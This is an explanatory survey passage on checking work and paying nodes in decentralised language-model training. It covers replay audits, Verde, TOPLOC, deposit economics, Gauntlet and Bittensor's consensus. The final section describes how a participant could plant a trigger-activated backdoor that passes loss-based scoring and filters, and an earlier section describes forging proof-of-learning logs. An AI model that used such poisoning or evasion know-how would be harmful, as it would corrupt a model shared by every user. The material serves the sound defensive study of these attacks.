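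Different chips can get different answers to the same sum because they add the numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the chip first adds 1 to −65,504, it rounds the result, −65,503, back to −65,504, because 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart. Adding 65,504 then gives 0. In another example, the correct answer to a short multiplication of two lists was 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S returned 0.

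*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why different machines get different results. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Apple's chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different platforms also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

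A checker can allow for these differences by accepting any result within a tolerance, but a dishonest node can then submit wrong results that fall within it. Alternatively, the network can make every chip do its arithmetic in the same order, which slows training. Badash and colleagues avoid the slowdown for matrix multiplication, which is the largest part of a training step but not all of it. They worked out by experiment how three generations of Nvidia chips add numbers, then wrote a program that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The checker only needs to know which chip the node used.

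### Replaying parts of a training log

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea of checking a node's training log. The node regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and records which data it used between checkpoints. A verifier picks the intervals in which the weights changed most, reruns each one from its starting checkpoint, and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the ending checkpoints.

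Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that faking a log could take much less work than producing an honest one, which the method was supposed to prevent. A cheat who has the finished model can invent the intermediate checkpoints, then adjust the data until training on it appears to lead from one checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented more attacks. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, cite the 2022 paper for the danger of tolerances, which let an attacker build up small changes that each pass the check.

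Later designs fix the data and its order before training starts, so a dishonest node can no longer invent data to fit a false log. The node also publishes a hash of its checkpoints before anyone knows which intervals the verifiers will check. In *SEDULity* (2025), for example, each member of a verification committee recomputes its own random selection of training stages.

Su and colleagues also replaced the test for whether a node's result is close enough to the verifier's. They ran the same honest training on ten types of chip and measured how much the resulting gradients differed at many percentiles, because an average could hide a large change to a few numbers. They used these measurements to set a limit at each percentile, then tripled the limits as a safety margin. A verifier replays an interval and computes the gradient at its own endpoint and at the node's claimed endpoint. It rejects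 the interval if the difference exceeds the limit at any percentile.

This test caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, including a node that skipped a tenth of each batch. Su and colleagues then tried an attacker who knew the test's limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as those limits allowed. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, the attack never succeeded against the new test on a language model with 4 billion weights. It always succeeded against a proof-of-learning-style test, which measured the distance between the two sets of weights. When a committee of five checked 5% of the intervals, verification added 14.3% to the computation in a job that adjusted only 25 million of the model's weights.

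Xia and colleagues require an exact match instead. They replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. The verifier needs the same type of chip and the same software as the node. Keeping a record and doing the arithmetic in a fixed order slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

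Spot checks catch frequent cheating much more reliably than rare cheating. If k of N steps are false and the verifier picks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{s}\bigg/\binom{N}{s}$$

If a node reports 200 training steps and 10 are checked at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating checks on steps where the reported loss or the size of the update looked unusual. When the cheating node had raised the learning rate, this cut the time needed for a 90% chance of picking a false step by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the node had skipped updates, the false steps didn't look unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than random checking.

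These checks suit networks whose nodes train alone between exchanges, because the verifier already has the shared weights that every node starts the round with. Replaying the round still takes as much computing as the original work.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Verde, a protocol from the company Gensyn, gives the same job to at least two nodes. A referee investigates only if their results differ, and it can be a computer far too weak to train the model.

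1. Each node sends the referee hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The nodes rerun those 400 steps and send 20 new hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. Another round leaves a single step.
3. Each node then sends a hash for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
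4. If the nodes disagree about the operation's inputs or about which operation comes next, the referee can settle the matter from the earlier hashes and the published model design. If they disagree only about the output, the referee repeats that one operation.

The nodes repeat less than 6% of the training with 20 checkpoints per round and less than 1.1% with 100, but at 100 the checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights take up a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

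If two or more nodes run the same job and a referee settles any dispute between their results, one honest node is enough to get the right answer, whereas a vote needs an honest majority. But if all the nodes assigned to a job collude, they can send the same false result, and the referee has no dispute to investigate. The network also has to run each job at least twice.

Verde works only if honest nodes get identical results, so Gensyn wrote RepOps, a library of operations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. In Arun and colleagues' tests, training a model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 and 374% longer on an older, smaller chip. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. Each test used a single chip.

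Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended the method to a full training run on 48 Nvidia H100s. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of every step. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer graphics card or an Apple laptop and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating the whole run on one H100 would take more than three years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

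Open-1B trained at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software. Partly for this reason, it was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it averaged 50.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. Giving every job to two nodes, as Verde requires, would raise the total machine time to about ten times that of ordinary training. Open-1B was also trained on a cluster that Gensyn rented and controlled, so exact reproduction among strangers' machines across the internet is still untested at this scale.

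### Fingerprints of generated text

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, found a way to check one part of training with much less computing. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to maths and programming problems, software grades them, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the weights, so Prime Intellect let anyone's machines generate answers while its own trusted cluster updated the weights.

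A node could cheat by using a smaller, cheaper model. To prevent this, INTELLECT-2 used a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TOPLOC*. Every 32 tokens, the node picks the 128 activations from the model's last layer with the largest absolute values, because rounding affects these least. It then compresses their positions and values into a polynomial. For example, if position 3 holds the value 7 and position 5 holds 11, the line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so 2 and 1 can replace all four numbers. The resulting fingerprint for 128 points takes up 258 bytes.

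In TOPLOC, a validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the activations with the fingerprint. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because a model must write tokens one after another but can read them all at once. The validator rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much. Across different chips and software, honest nodes had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding a short instruction to the prompt caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, which included a model with 70 billion weights. In INTELLECT-2, it slowed the nodes by about 1%.

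TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between honest 16-bit calculations and 8-bit ones, which take less computing power, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. A node could also generate the text with a small model and use the large one only to compute the fingerprints. To detect this, INTELLECT-2's validators checked how probable each token was under the large model. They also rejected answers that ended at an implausible point. A fixed formula assigned the problems so that nodes couldn't pick easy ones. A node that failed a check lost its deposit and was removed from the network.

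The validators were trusted machines, and Prime Intellect ran the software that assigned the work. The method also doesn't work for ordinary training, because validators can reread a text quickly but have no quick way to replay a training step.

### Mathematical proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data showing that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. The checker doesn't have to trust that person or own a powerful computer, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *Crypto x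 AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than running a finished model because it is longer, often involves randomness, and carries information from each step to the next.

Researchers have therefore tried to prove narrower claims. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, on models with billions of weights. Liang and colleagues prove only how well a finished model performs. The trainer publishes a commitment that fixes the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. In benchmarks of the main operations, generating the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking it took less than half a second. Such a proof could support a claim about a released model's quality, but it can't show which node did the training or whether anyone did the number of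 steps they charged for.

With trusted hardware, a network relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of on mathematics. Some processors have a sealed area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside. A network could then pay only for work from enclaves running the approved training program. *EigenAI* (2026) instead uses enclaves for checking. If someone disputes a model's output, a committee reruns the model inside enclaves, and the operator loses its deposit if at least two-thirds of the votes are for a mismatch.

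Enclaves are efficient, but Su and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only if the enclave stays isolated and the chip doesn't leak information through side channels such as timing. Recent research has found such weaknesses in AI workloads. The danger is greater in an open network than in a data centre because the person with a motive to break into the chip keeps it at home and has physical access to it.

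| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a tolerance (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion weights, only some of them trained | 14.3% more computing when checking 5% of intervals | Changes small enough to fit the tolerance |
| Exact replay on matching chips (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 13–50% slower training at 7 billion | Rare false steps that the sample misses |
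| Verde with RepOps | 8 billion, fine-tuning only | 126% longer per node, with at least two nodes | Collusion among all nodes on a job |
| Open-1B | 1.6 billion, full training | About 5 times slower | Steps that nobody replays |
| TOPLOC | 70 billion, generating text only | About 1% slower in INTELLECT-2 | Small changes to the model |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion, finished model only | 131 seconds per proof for the main operations | Says nothing about how training happened |

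### How large must the deposit be?

Random checks deter cheating only if getting caught costs more than cheating saves. Many networks therefore require each node to lock up a deposit of money, called a stake, and they slash (destroy) it if they catch the node cheating.

Suppose a job pays a reward r and costs c to do honestly. The network audits each job with probability p, and an audit always detects cheating. An honest node earns r − c. A node that does no work keeps the reward if nobody audits it, and otherwise loses its stake S and gets no reward. On average it earns (1 − p)r − pS. Honesty pays better when

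$$r - c > (1-p)\,r - pS, \quad\text{or}\quad p\,(r+S) > c$$

Suppose a job pays a reward of r = 10, costs the node c = 8 to run, and is audited with probability p = 0.05. For honest work to earn more than cheating, the reward plus the stake, r + S, must exceed c / p = 160, so the stake must exceed 150. That is 15 times the reward and 75 times the honest node's profit of 2. If the network audits 1% of jobs, the stake must exceed 790, and if it audits 20%, the stake must exceed 30.

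Extra audits can be worth their cost when checking is cheap. For a million-step job, Su and colleagues calculated that checking 5% of intervals instead of 1% would raise the committee's bill from $1.24 to $6.20 but cut the required deposit from $2,436 to $493.

The simple rule covers a node that only wants to save money, but a saboteur may do all the work and alter just a small part of it. Su and colleagues' version of the rule adds the private benefit a node gets from undetected cheating. If a saboteur would gain 100 from a successful attack and saves nothing on computing, the stake in the example must exceed 1,890, though no deposit will deter someone who cares more about the damage than the money.

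Mistaken accusations weaken the rule from both sides. Let e be the probability that the network wrongly rejects an honest job. The condition becomes

$$(p-e)\,(r+S) > c$$

If e is 0.5%, the stake must rise from 150 to about 168, and the honest node's average profit falls from 2 to about 1.1. If e is 1%, the stake must exceed 190, but the honest node only breaks even at 190 and loses money at any higher stake. In general, e must be smaller than p multiplied by the profit margin, here 0.05 × 20%. Even a small error rate per interval can produce a large e, because one audit may check many intervals. A test that wrongly rejects 0.4% of honest intervals will fail about one honest job in ten if it checks 25 intervals in each. Su and colleagues measured false rejection rates of up to 0.43% before they tripled their limits, and saw no false rejections in their main attack tests afterwards.

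Validators may also skip the checks. If cheating is rare, a validator that approves everything will almost always be right and avoids the work of checking. If half the audits are fake, the true audit probability in the example is 2.5% and the necessary stake rises to 310. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) describes a solution from a storage network, where auditors earn a fixed fee for each successful audit they report. The network randomly asks auditors for evidence behind their reports and slashes those who can't provide it. A training network could also plant deliberately false updates and slash the validators that approve them.

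Finally, locking up money has a cost. If a node's operator could earn 10% a year elsewhere and the stake of 150 stays locked for a month per job, the operator gives up 1.25 per job, more than half the profit. Cheats bear the same cost, so it doesn't affect whether cheating pays better than honesty, but fewer honest operators will find it worth joining. Large deposits also exclude people who have suitable chips but little cash, even if the network is formally open to everyone.

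### Correct computation on harmful data

All these methods check whether a node carried out a specified calculation, but that calculation may itself be harmful. If the agreed dataset contains text designed to plant a backdoor, an honest node will train on it, and every replay will match the node's results. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from what their audits can detect.

Exact replay helps to find the cause of a problem. Donaghy and colleagues point out that it can reveal training on undisclosed data, so an auditor knows exactly which texts could have influenced the model. But someone still has to recognise the harmful ones among hundreds of millions of documents. Liang and colleagues' proofs can certify a model's score on a safety test, but a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase will not affect the score unless the auditor includes that phrase in the test.

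## How can nodes be paid for useful work rather than for gaming the score?

A self-interested node wants the largest payment for the least work, whereas a hostile node wants to damage or steer the model and may spend money to do so. Robust aggregation rules do little to stop self-interested nodes, and Krum can even help them. Krum favours updates that are close to other updates, so copying an update gives both the copy and the original an advantage.

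A node free rides when it collects payment without doing the work, for instance by sending random numbers or an old update. Copying is a form of free riding in which a node uploads another node's update as its own. Sybil identities are many false identities that one party runs to gain votes, rewards or influence. Nodes can also collude with validators, who give them high scores in return for part of the payment.

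The pay rule can encourage free riding. In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026), 30 nodes trained a small digit classifier. Two sent zeros, two sent random noise and one sent its update from five rounds earlier. One version of the system paid each node according to its score, so the nodes sending noise earned almost nothing. A more private version used a zero-knowledge proof to show only that a node's score had reached a fixed threshold, and paid the same amount to every node that passed. Late in training, the nodes sending noise regularly passed and earned as much as honest nodes.

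### What replaces one identity, one reward

Suppose a network splits 100 coins equally among ten nodes, so each gets 10. If the owner of one node registers ten more identities, each of the 20 gets 5, and the owner collects 55 coins through 11 identities. The new identities cost almost nothing, because a blockchain identity is just a pair of cryptographic keys that a computer generates in a moment.

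False identities also give an attacker influence over the model. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that aggregation rules usually weight participants by their number or by how much data they claim to have. The attacker can vary the updates sent from each identity slightly so that they don't look like duplicates. The paper proposes a registry that admits only authorised participants, which suits hospitals but is incompatible with a permissionless network.

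Paying nodes in proportion to their stake, the money they lock up, removes the gain from splitting it across several accounts. An owner with 100 coins earns the same from one account as from ten accounts with 10 coins each. But stake measures wealth, and a rich node may do poor work. *Fortytwo* (2025) objects that proof of work, which requires computation for each identity, also favours people with more capital.

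A hardware requirement has a different weakness, because it makes false identities expensive only if the network can check whether each one trained. At Covenant-72B's eight B200 chips per node, an owner running ten honest nodes would need 80 chips, but nodes that copied their updates instead of training would need none.

Reputation systems give more weight to nodes with a record of good work. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tested this in a network that voted on whether to accept a new version of a model, with false identities making up 30% of the members. Voting by reputation gave the right verdict 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each newcomer had to solve a computing puzzle and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed stake. The puzzle took only five seconds, so an attacker could create all 300 false identities with 25 minutes of computing. The false identities had no record of useful work,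 so the test doesn't show how well reputation works against a patient attacker, who could behave well for weeks and then cheat.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet, a payment system that measures how much each update improves the model. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. Verde and proof-of-learning check whether a node carried out a prescribed calculation, whereas Gauntlet lets nodes depart from the standard training program, for instance by processing more text, and pays them more if this makes their update better.

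A validator first runs quick checks on many nodes (in Covenant-72B, on all of them). A node fails if its update is missing, has the wrong format or arrives outside a short upload window. Each node also sends two numbers from each block of its weights, which the validator compares with its own copy to check that the node's model is current. In Gauntlet's first run, each round moved every weight up or down by the same fixed amount, so dividing the average difference by that amount gave roughly the number of rounds the node had missed. The node failed if the result was above three. Each failure cut part of the node's score by a quarter, so four in a row reduced that part to about 32% of its original value.

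The main test takes more computing, so the validator applies it to a few randomly chosen nodes per round, five in the first run. It measures the model's loss L on a small batch of text D, applies node p's update Δ, and measures the loss again:

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

A positive score means the update helped. The step size β is smaller than in real training because one node's update is noisier than an average of many, and a full step could make a good update look harmful.

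A node can lower the loss by copying another node's update, so the validator needs evidence that the node did the training itself. Each round, the validator assigns every node its own portion of the data, then compares how much the node's update lowers the loss on that portion and on random text. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so a larger improvement on the assigned portion suggests that the node trained on it.

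Suppose node A trains honestly. Its update lowers the loss by 0.012 on its assigned text and by 0.008 on random text, so A gets +1 for the round. Node B uploads a copy of A's update. The copy also lowers the loss on random text by 0.008, so B looks as useful as A. But A's update was not trained on B's assigned text. The loss on that text might fall by 0.007 in one round and 0.009 in the next, so B gets −1 and then +1.

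The validator keeps a running average μ of these results:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,\mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\times(\pm 1)$$

If γ is 0.9 and both nodes start at zero, ten straight successes bring A's average to 0.65, while B's stays near zero. Even an honest node can easily fail a single comparison, but if A passed only 70% of its comparisons, its average would settle around 0.4, still well above B's.

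The validator also keeps a running ranking. Loss scores change so much from round to round that a node doing the same work can score well in one round and poorly in the next. The order of the nodes within a round is steadier, so the validator enters that order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A node's final score is its rating multiplied by μ. If A and B both have a rating of 20, A scores 13 and B scores about zero.

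To turn scores into payments, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each node's score, squares the result and pays in proportion. Squaring is meant to discourage owners from splitting their hardware among several identities. If an owner runs ten chips as separate nodes, and each scores 1 point above the lowest score, they earn ten shares in total. A single node with all ten chips earns 100 shares if it scores 10 points above the lowest, but only four if it scores 2 points above. Combining the chips earns more only if it multiplies the points above the lowest score by more than the square root of ten, about 3.2, and Gauntlet's design does not guarantee that.

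The scores also determine whose work enters the model. The first run averaged updates from only the 15 highest-scoring nodes, with equal weight. It divided each update by its own length so that no node could dominate by sending huge numbers. Covenant-72B scaled updates by their median length instead.

Lidin and colleagues tested the ranking in simulations. A node that processed twice the usual amount of text rose above an ordinary one, and a node three rounds behind quickly fell. The simulations did not include a copier, so the assigned-data test remains unproven. A copier might pass it by training briefly on its assigned text and adding the result to someone else's update, since the test records only which of two numbers is larger. An owner with two identities might train one update on both assigned portions and upload it twice. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour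 may escape the scoring and that a bad update can do damage before the node's score falls.

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds, and anyone could join. On three tests, the model scored within half a percentage point of one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Its loss fell faster than the conventional model's for the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments led nodes to process extra text. Nobody could measure how much text they processed, but the estimate is 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model, so reaching similar scores in the same number of steps may have taken more computing.

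### What Covenant-72B tested

Covenant-72B was a far larger trial of the same system, run by Covenant AI, which has since left Bittensor. Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two models of similar size trained in data centres.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
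| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (common-sense reading) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2 and K2, with less training text. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differed in their data, training methods and way of splitting text into tokens. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it does not mean a network has caught up with today's leading companies. The team later trained a chat version, which did better than the chat versions of both other models at following instructions and on a hard maths test, but well below K2's on school maths problems. The team did this further training offline, so those results provide little evidence about the network.

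Communication was less of an obstacle than in INTELLECT-1. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so nodes spent 94.5% of the time training.

There is much less evidence about cheating. A good model could mean that few nodes cheated or that Gauntlet caught the ones that did, but the model could also be good if Gauntlet paid some copiers, because copied updates may do little harm. If five of 20 selected updates were copies, the average would give extra weight to the originals and the model would probably still improve, but the network would pay for 20 nodes' work and get only 15.

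On average, 24.4 nodes sent updates each round and the validator selected 16.9. Some of the rejected updates may have come from copiers, but others were of low quality or failed a routine check, and the averages don't show how many fell into each group. At least 70 identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as the minimum number of participants because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several identities, so the number of independent owners could be lower.

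A proper test of the payment scheme would deliberately include nodes that copy updates, send noise or run several identities, then report how much each earned. The results for Covenant-72B cover the model's quality, communication and participation, but include no such test.

### Prizes, piecework and IOTA

Another Bittensor project, on Subnet 9, began with a contest in which each participant trained a whole model alone and the network rewarded only the best. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report that participants produced models of up to 14 billion parameters, some of which beat established models such as GPT-2 Large, but that the "winner-takes-all" rewards led participants to hoard their models.

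Publishing an improved model gives every rival a better starting point, so its owner is better off holding it back until it can win. The contest also wastes computing. Macrocosmos, the company that runs the subnet, explains in *Why IOTA is different* that each step kept only the best model. If ten participants did equal amounts of computing, the network used one result and the other nine participants earned nothing.

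IOTA, which replaced the contest in June 2025, splits one model into slices and pays nodes for the work they complete. A central program called the orchestrator assigns the slices and decides when nodes merge their weights. Validators check randomly chosen nodes, without telling them, by repeating part of their training and comparing the results. If the work passes the check, the node earns points for every batch it calculated gradients for (a backward pass).

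Points expire after a fixed period. If a node earns 300 points in one period of checking and 200 in the next, it has 500 until the first 300 expire. A long expiry period makes income steadier but lets a node that has stopped working keep its rewards for longer. If points last ten hours and nodes fully synchronise every half hour, each node's payment depends on about 20 checks. Simulations by Quinque and colleagues suggested that IOTA would need to synchronise several times an hour to keep the expiry period below ten hours.

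Gauntlet rewards a node that finds a better way to train, but its scores are noisy. IOTA's payments are easier to predict, but a node must follow the prescribed calculation closely enough for a validator to reproduce it. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement leaves no room for nodes to improve the training method.

The scoring later changed. According to Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, validators now score activations from forward passes, the part of the calculation that produces predictions. They check whether a node's activations are consistent over time and agree with those of other nodes on the same slice, and they look for signs of repetition or other shortcuts. Using several checks makes it harder to game any one of them. However, agreement is useful evidence only if most nodes on that slice are honest.

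A node's payment depends on its share of all the points in its training run. For example, a node with 5% of the points receives 2.25% of the subnet's total rewards (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9) if the run receives half of those rewards and the network destroys a tenth of the run's share. The operators can raise or lower a node's score with a multiplier, remove a node at any time, or ban all of one owner's nodes. These powers help against cheats that the automatic checks miss, but nodes must trust the operators to treat them fairly.

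TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos Makes the Case for Liquid Training Over Bigger GPU Clusters* reports that Macrocosmos has since trained larger models, with 100 billion parameters, at 30% of the usual cost through its Orion-100B project. The claim that Covenant-72B is the largest run of its kind therefore applies as of its publication in March 2026.

### Paying each node for its share of the improvement

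Counting pieces of work is simple, but some help the model more than others. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit for a joint result among the nodes. A node's Shapley value is how much the result improves when that node joins, averaged over every possible order in which the nodes could join one at a time.

Suppose nodes A and B send almost identical updates. Either update alone lowers the loss by 6 units, and both together also lower it by 6. A contributes 6 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 3, and so is B's.

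The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of nodes. An exact calculation needs the result for every possible group, and 20 nodes can form more than a million groups. Every round, the validator would have to combine each group's updates and measure the loss. It can instead sample some of the orders in which nodes could be added, but then a node's payment depends partly on which orders the validator happens to draw.

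Payments are also unstable. If B leaves, A's value doubles from 3 to 6 although A's work hasn't changed. The measurements are noisy, as Gauntlet's designers found, and Shapley values depend on small differences between them.

False identities also remain profitable. If A registers a second identity and sends the same update twice, three identical updates share the 6 units and each gets 2. A's owner now collects 4 instead of 3, while honest B gets 2 instead of 3. Shapley's formula divides the result fairly among the participants it is given, but it counts two identities as two participants even when the same person owns both.

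Quinque and colleagues propose CLASP for IOTA, a method based on Shapley values that takes less computation than calculating them exactly. The orchestrator sends each piece of text along a random route through the slices and records the route and the final loss. A node that often appears on routes with a high loss is probably doing something wrong.

CLASP was tested on a toy model with five slices and five nodes per slice. The loss averaged 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a bad node raised both by 10%. The bad nodes stood out clearly, as expected with such a large effect. With the same spread, a node that raised the loss by 10% would stand out from chance by three standard errors after about two pieces of text. A free rider that raised it by 0.1% would take roughly 18,000 pieces, and the normal loss would be changing in the meantime.

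The toy model also gave honest nodes undeserved credit if they shared a slice with a cheating node. A text that passes through an honest node cannot also pass through a cheating node on the same slice, so the honest node's average loss looks unusually low. That helps expose the cheating node, but it would distort payments based on the same numbers. CLASP also assumes that nobody falsifies the recorded losses and that nodes on different slices don't collude. Quinque and colleagues left CLASP out of IOTA's first release.

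### How Bittensor combines validators' scores

All these systems rely on validators, which can be lazy or corrupt, so Bittensor combines scores from several of them. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), the network had 128 subnets in March 2026, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, with up to 256 participants. Of each subnet's newly created currency, 41% went to the working nodes, which Bittensor calls miners, 41% to validators, and 18% to the subnet's owner.

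Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the method. Each validator publishes a score for every node it has evaluated. For each node, the network finds the highest score that validators holding at least half of the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. If validator i has stake S and gives node j the score W, and the ceiling for that node is $\overline{W}_j$, the node's total is

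$$R_j = \sum_i S_i \min(W_{ij}, \overline{W}_j)$$

The node's payment is proportional to its share of all the nodes' totals.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a node scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The third validator is colluding with the node. Validators with 60% of the stake support a score of at least 0.3, but only 25% support anything higher, so the ceiling is 0.3 and the score of 0.9 is cut to that level. The node's stake-weighted total is then 0.26 instead of 0.41. If the colluding validator held 55% of the stake, its score of 0.9 would become the ceiling and nothing would be cut. Bittensor's promised resistance to manipulation therefore applies only when honest validators hold a majority of the stake.

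Validators earn more when their scores stay close to the consensus. This discourages inflated scores but creates a second kind of free riding. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large validators used to wait for others to publish their scores, calculate the stake-weighted median and submit that. They evaluated nothing, yet earned more per unit of stake than any honest validator, because a copier can match the consensus almost exactly while an honest validator sometimes disagrees with it.

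To deter weight copying, Bittensor encrypts new scores and reveals them only after a delay, so a copier has to use old ones. This works only if the nodes' true ranking changes during the delay. When it doesn't, Bittensor concedes, "nothing can prevent weight copying". Copying would therefore be easy in a training run where the same well-equipped nodes stay at the top for weeks.

Combining scores also leaves some decisions with a single validator. In Gauntlet's first run, the validator with the most stake supplied both the list of nodes whose updates entered the model and the saved copies of the model that newcomers downloaded. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove.

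### How concentrated the stake is

The distribution of stake matters because the holders of half of it can set the ceiling for every score. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Stake was less concentrated in subnets that were older or had more participants.

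Daily, weekly and monthly snapshots gave much the same result, with 1% to 2% of wallets typically holding a majority of the stake. In a subnet with 256 participants, that is about three to five wallets. The snapshots are a useful check because some subnets had seen more than 10,000 wallets over the two years, which can make percentages of wallets misleading.

Lui and Sun also found that among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets. This is unsurprising because the formula pays validators partly for their stake. Among working nodes, reward had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. They conclude that Bittensor pays mainly for stake and only weakly for quality.

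The conclusion is less secure for working nodes than for validators. The published formula for paying a working node includes the validators' stake but not the node's own. Part of the correlation might arise because successful nodes leave their earnings locked up and so accumulate stake. Lui and Sun measured performance by Bittensor's own trust score, which reflects agreement among validators and is at best an indirect sign of good work. They work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and so predate IOTA and Covenant-72B.

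Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. In their simulations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the simulations did not account for holders changing their wallets in response. A large holder could split its stake among several wallets, each below the cap, and recover much of the lost influence.

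## Can a participant plant harmful behaviour in the shared model?

A hostile node that sends zeros or noise stops the model from learning, and everyone can see from the rising loss that something is wrong. A more careful attacker teaches the model harmful behaviour while its ordinary scores stay good, so nobody has a reason to look for the behaviour, and it reaches every user of the finished model. Often it is a backdoor activated by a secret trigger, such as a particular word in the input. Researchers have planted harmful behaviour in several training layouts, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that they trained themselves.

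### Why the usual checks pass a poisoned update

Robust aggregation rules such as Krum reject updates that look unusual, but an update that carries a backdoor can look ordinary. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called AlignIns, which flags updates whose signs or direction differ from the rest. The filter missed 3% to 25% of the attacker's updates and rejected more than a third of the honest ones, partly because each node had three neighbours and had to reject one of them every round.

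A different gap in loss-based scores is that they may miss harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. Gauntlet pays for updates that lower the loss on samples of text. Suppose an attacker trains on its assigned text and also on some examples containing the trigger. The validator's samples almost certainly lack the trigger, so the attacker's update should score about as well as an honest one. It should also pass Gauntlet's test of whether the attacker trained on the assigned text, because the attacker did. This is an inference from Gauntlet's design, not an experimental result.

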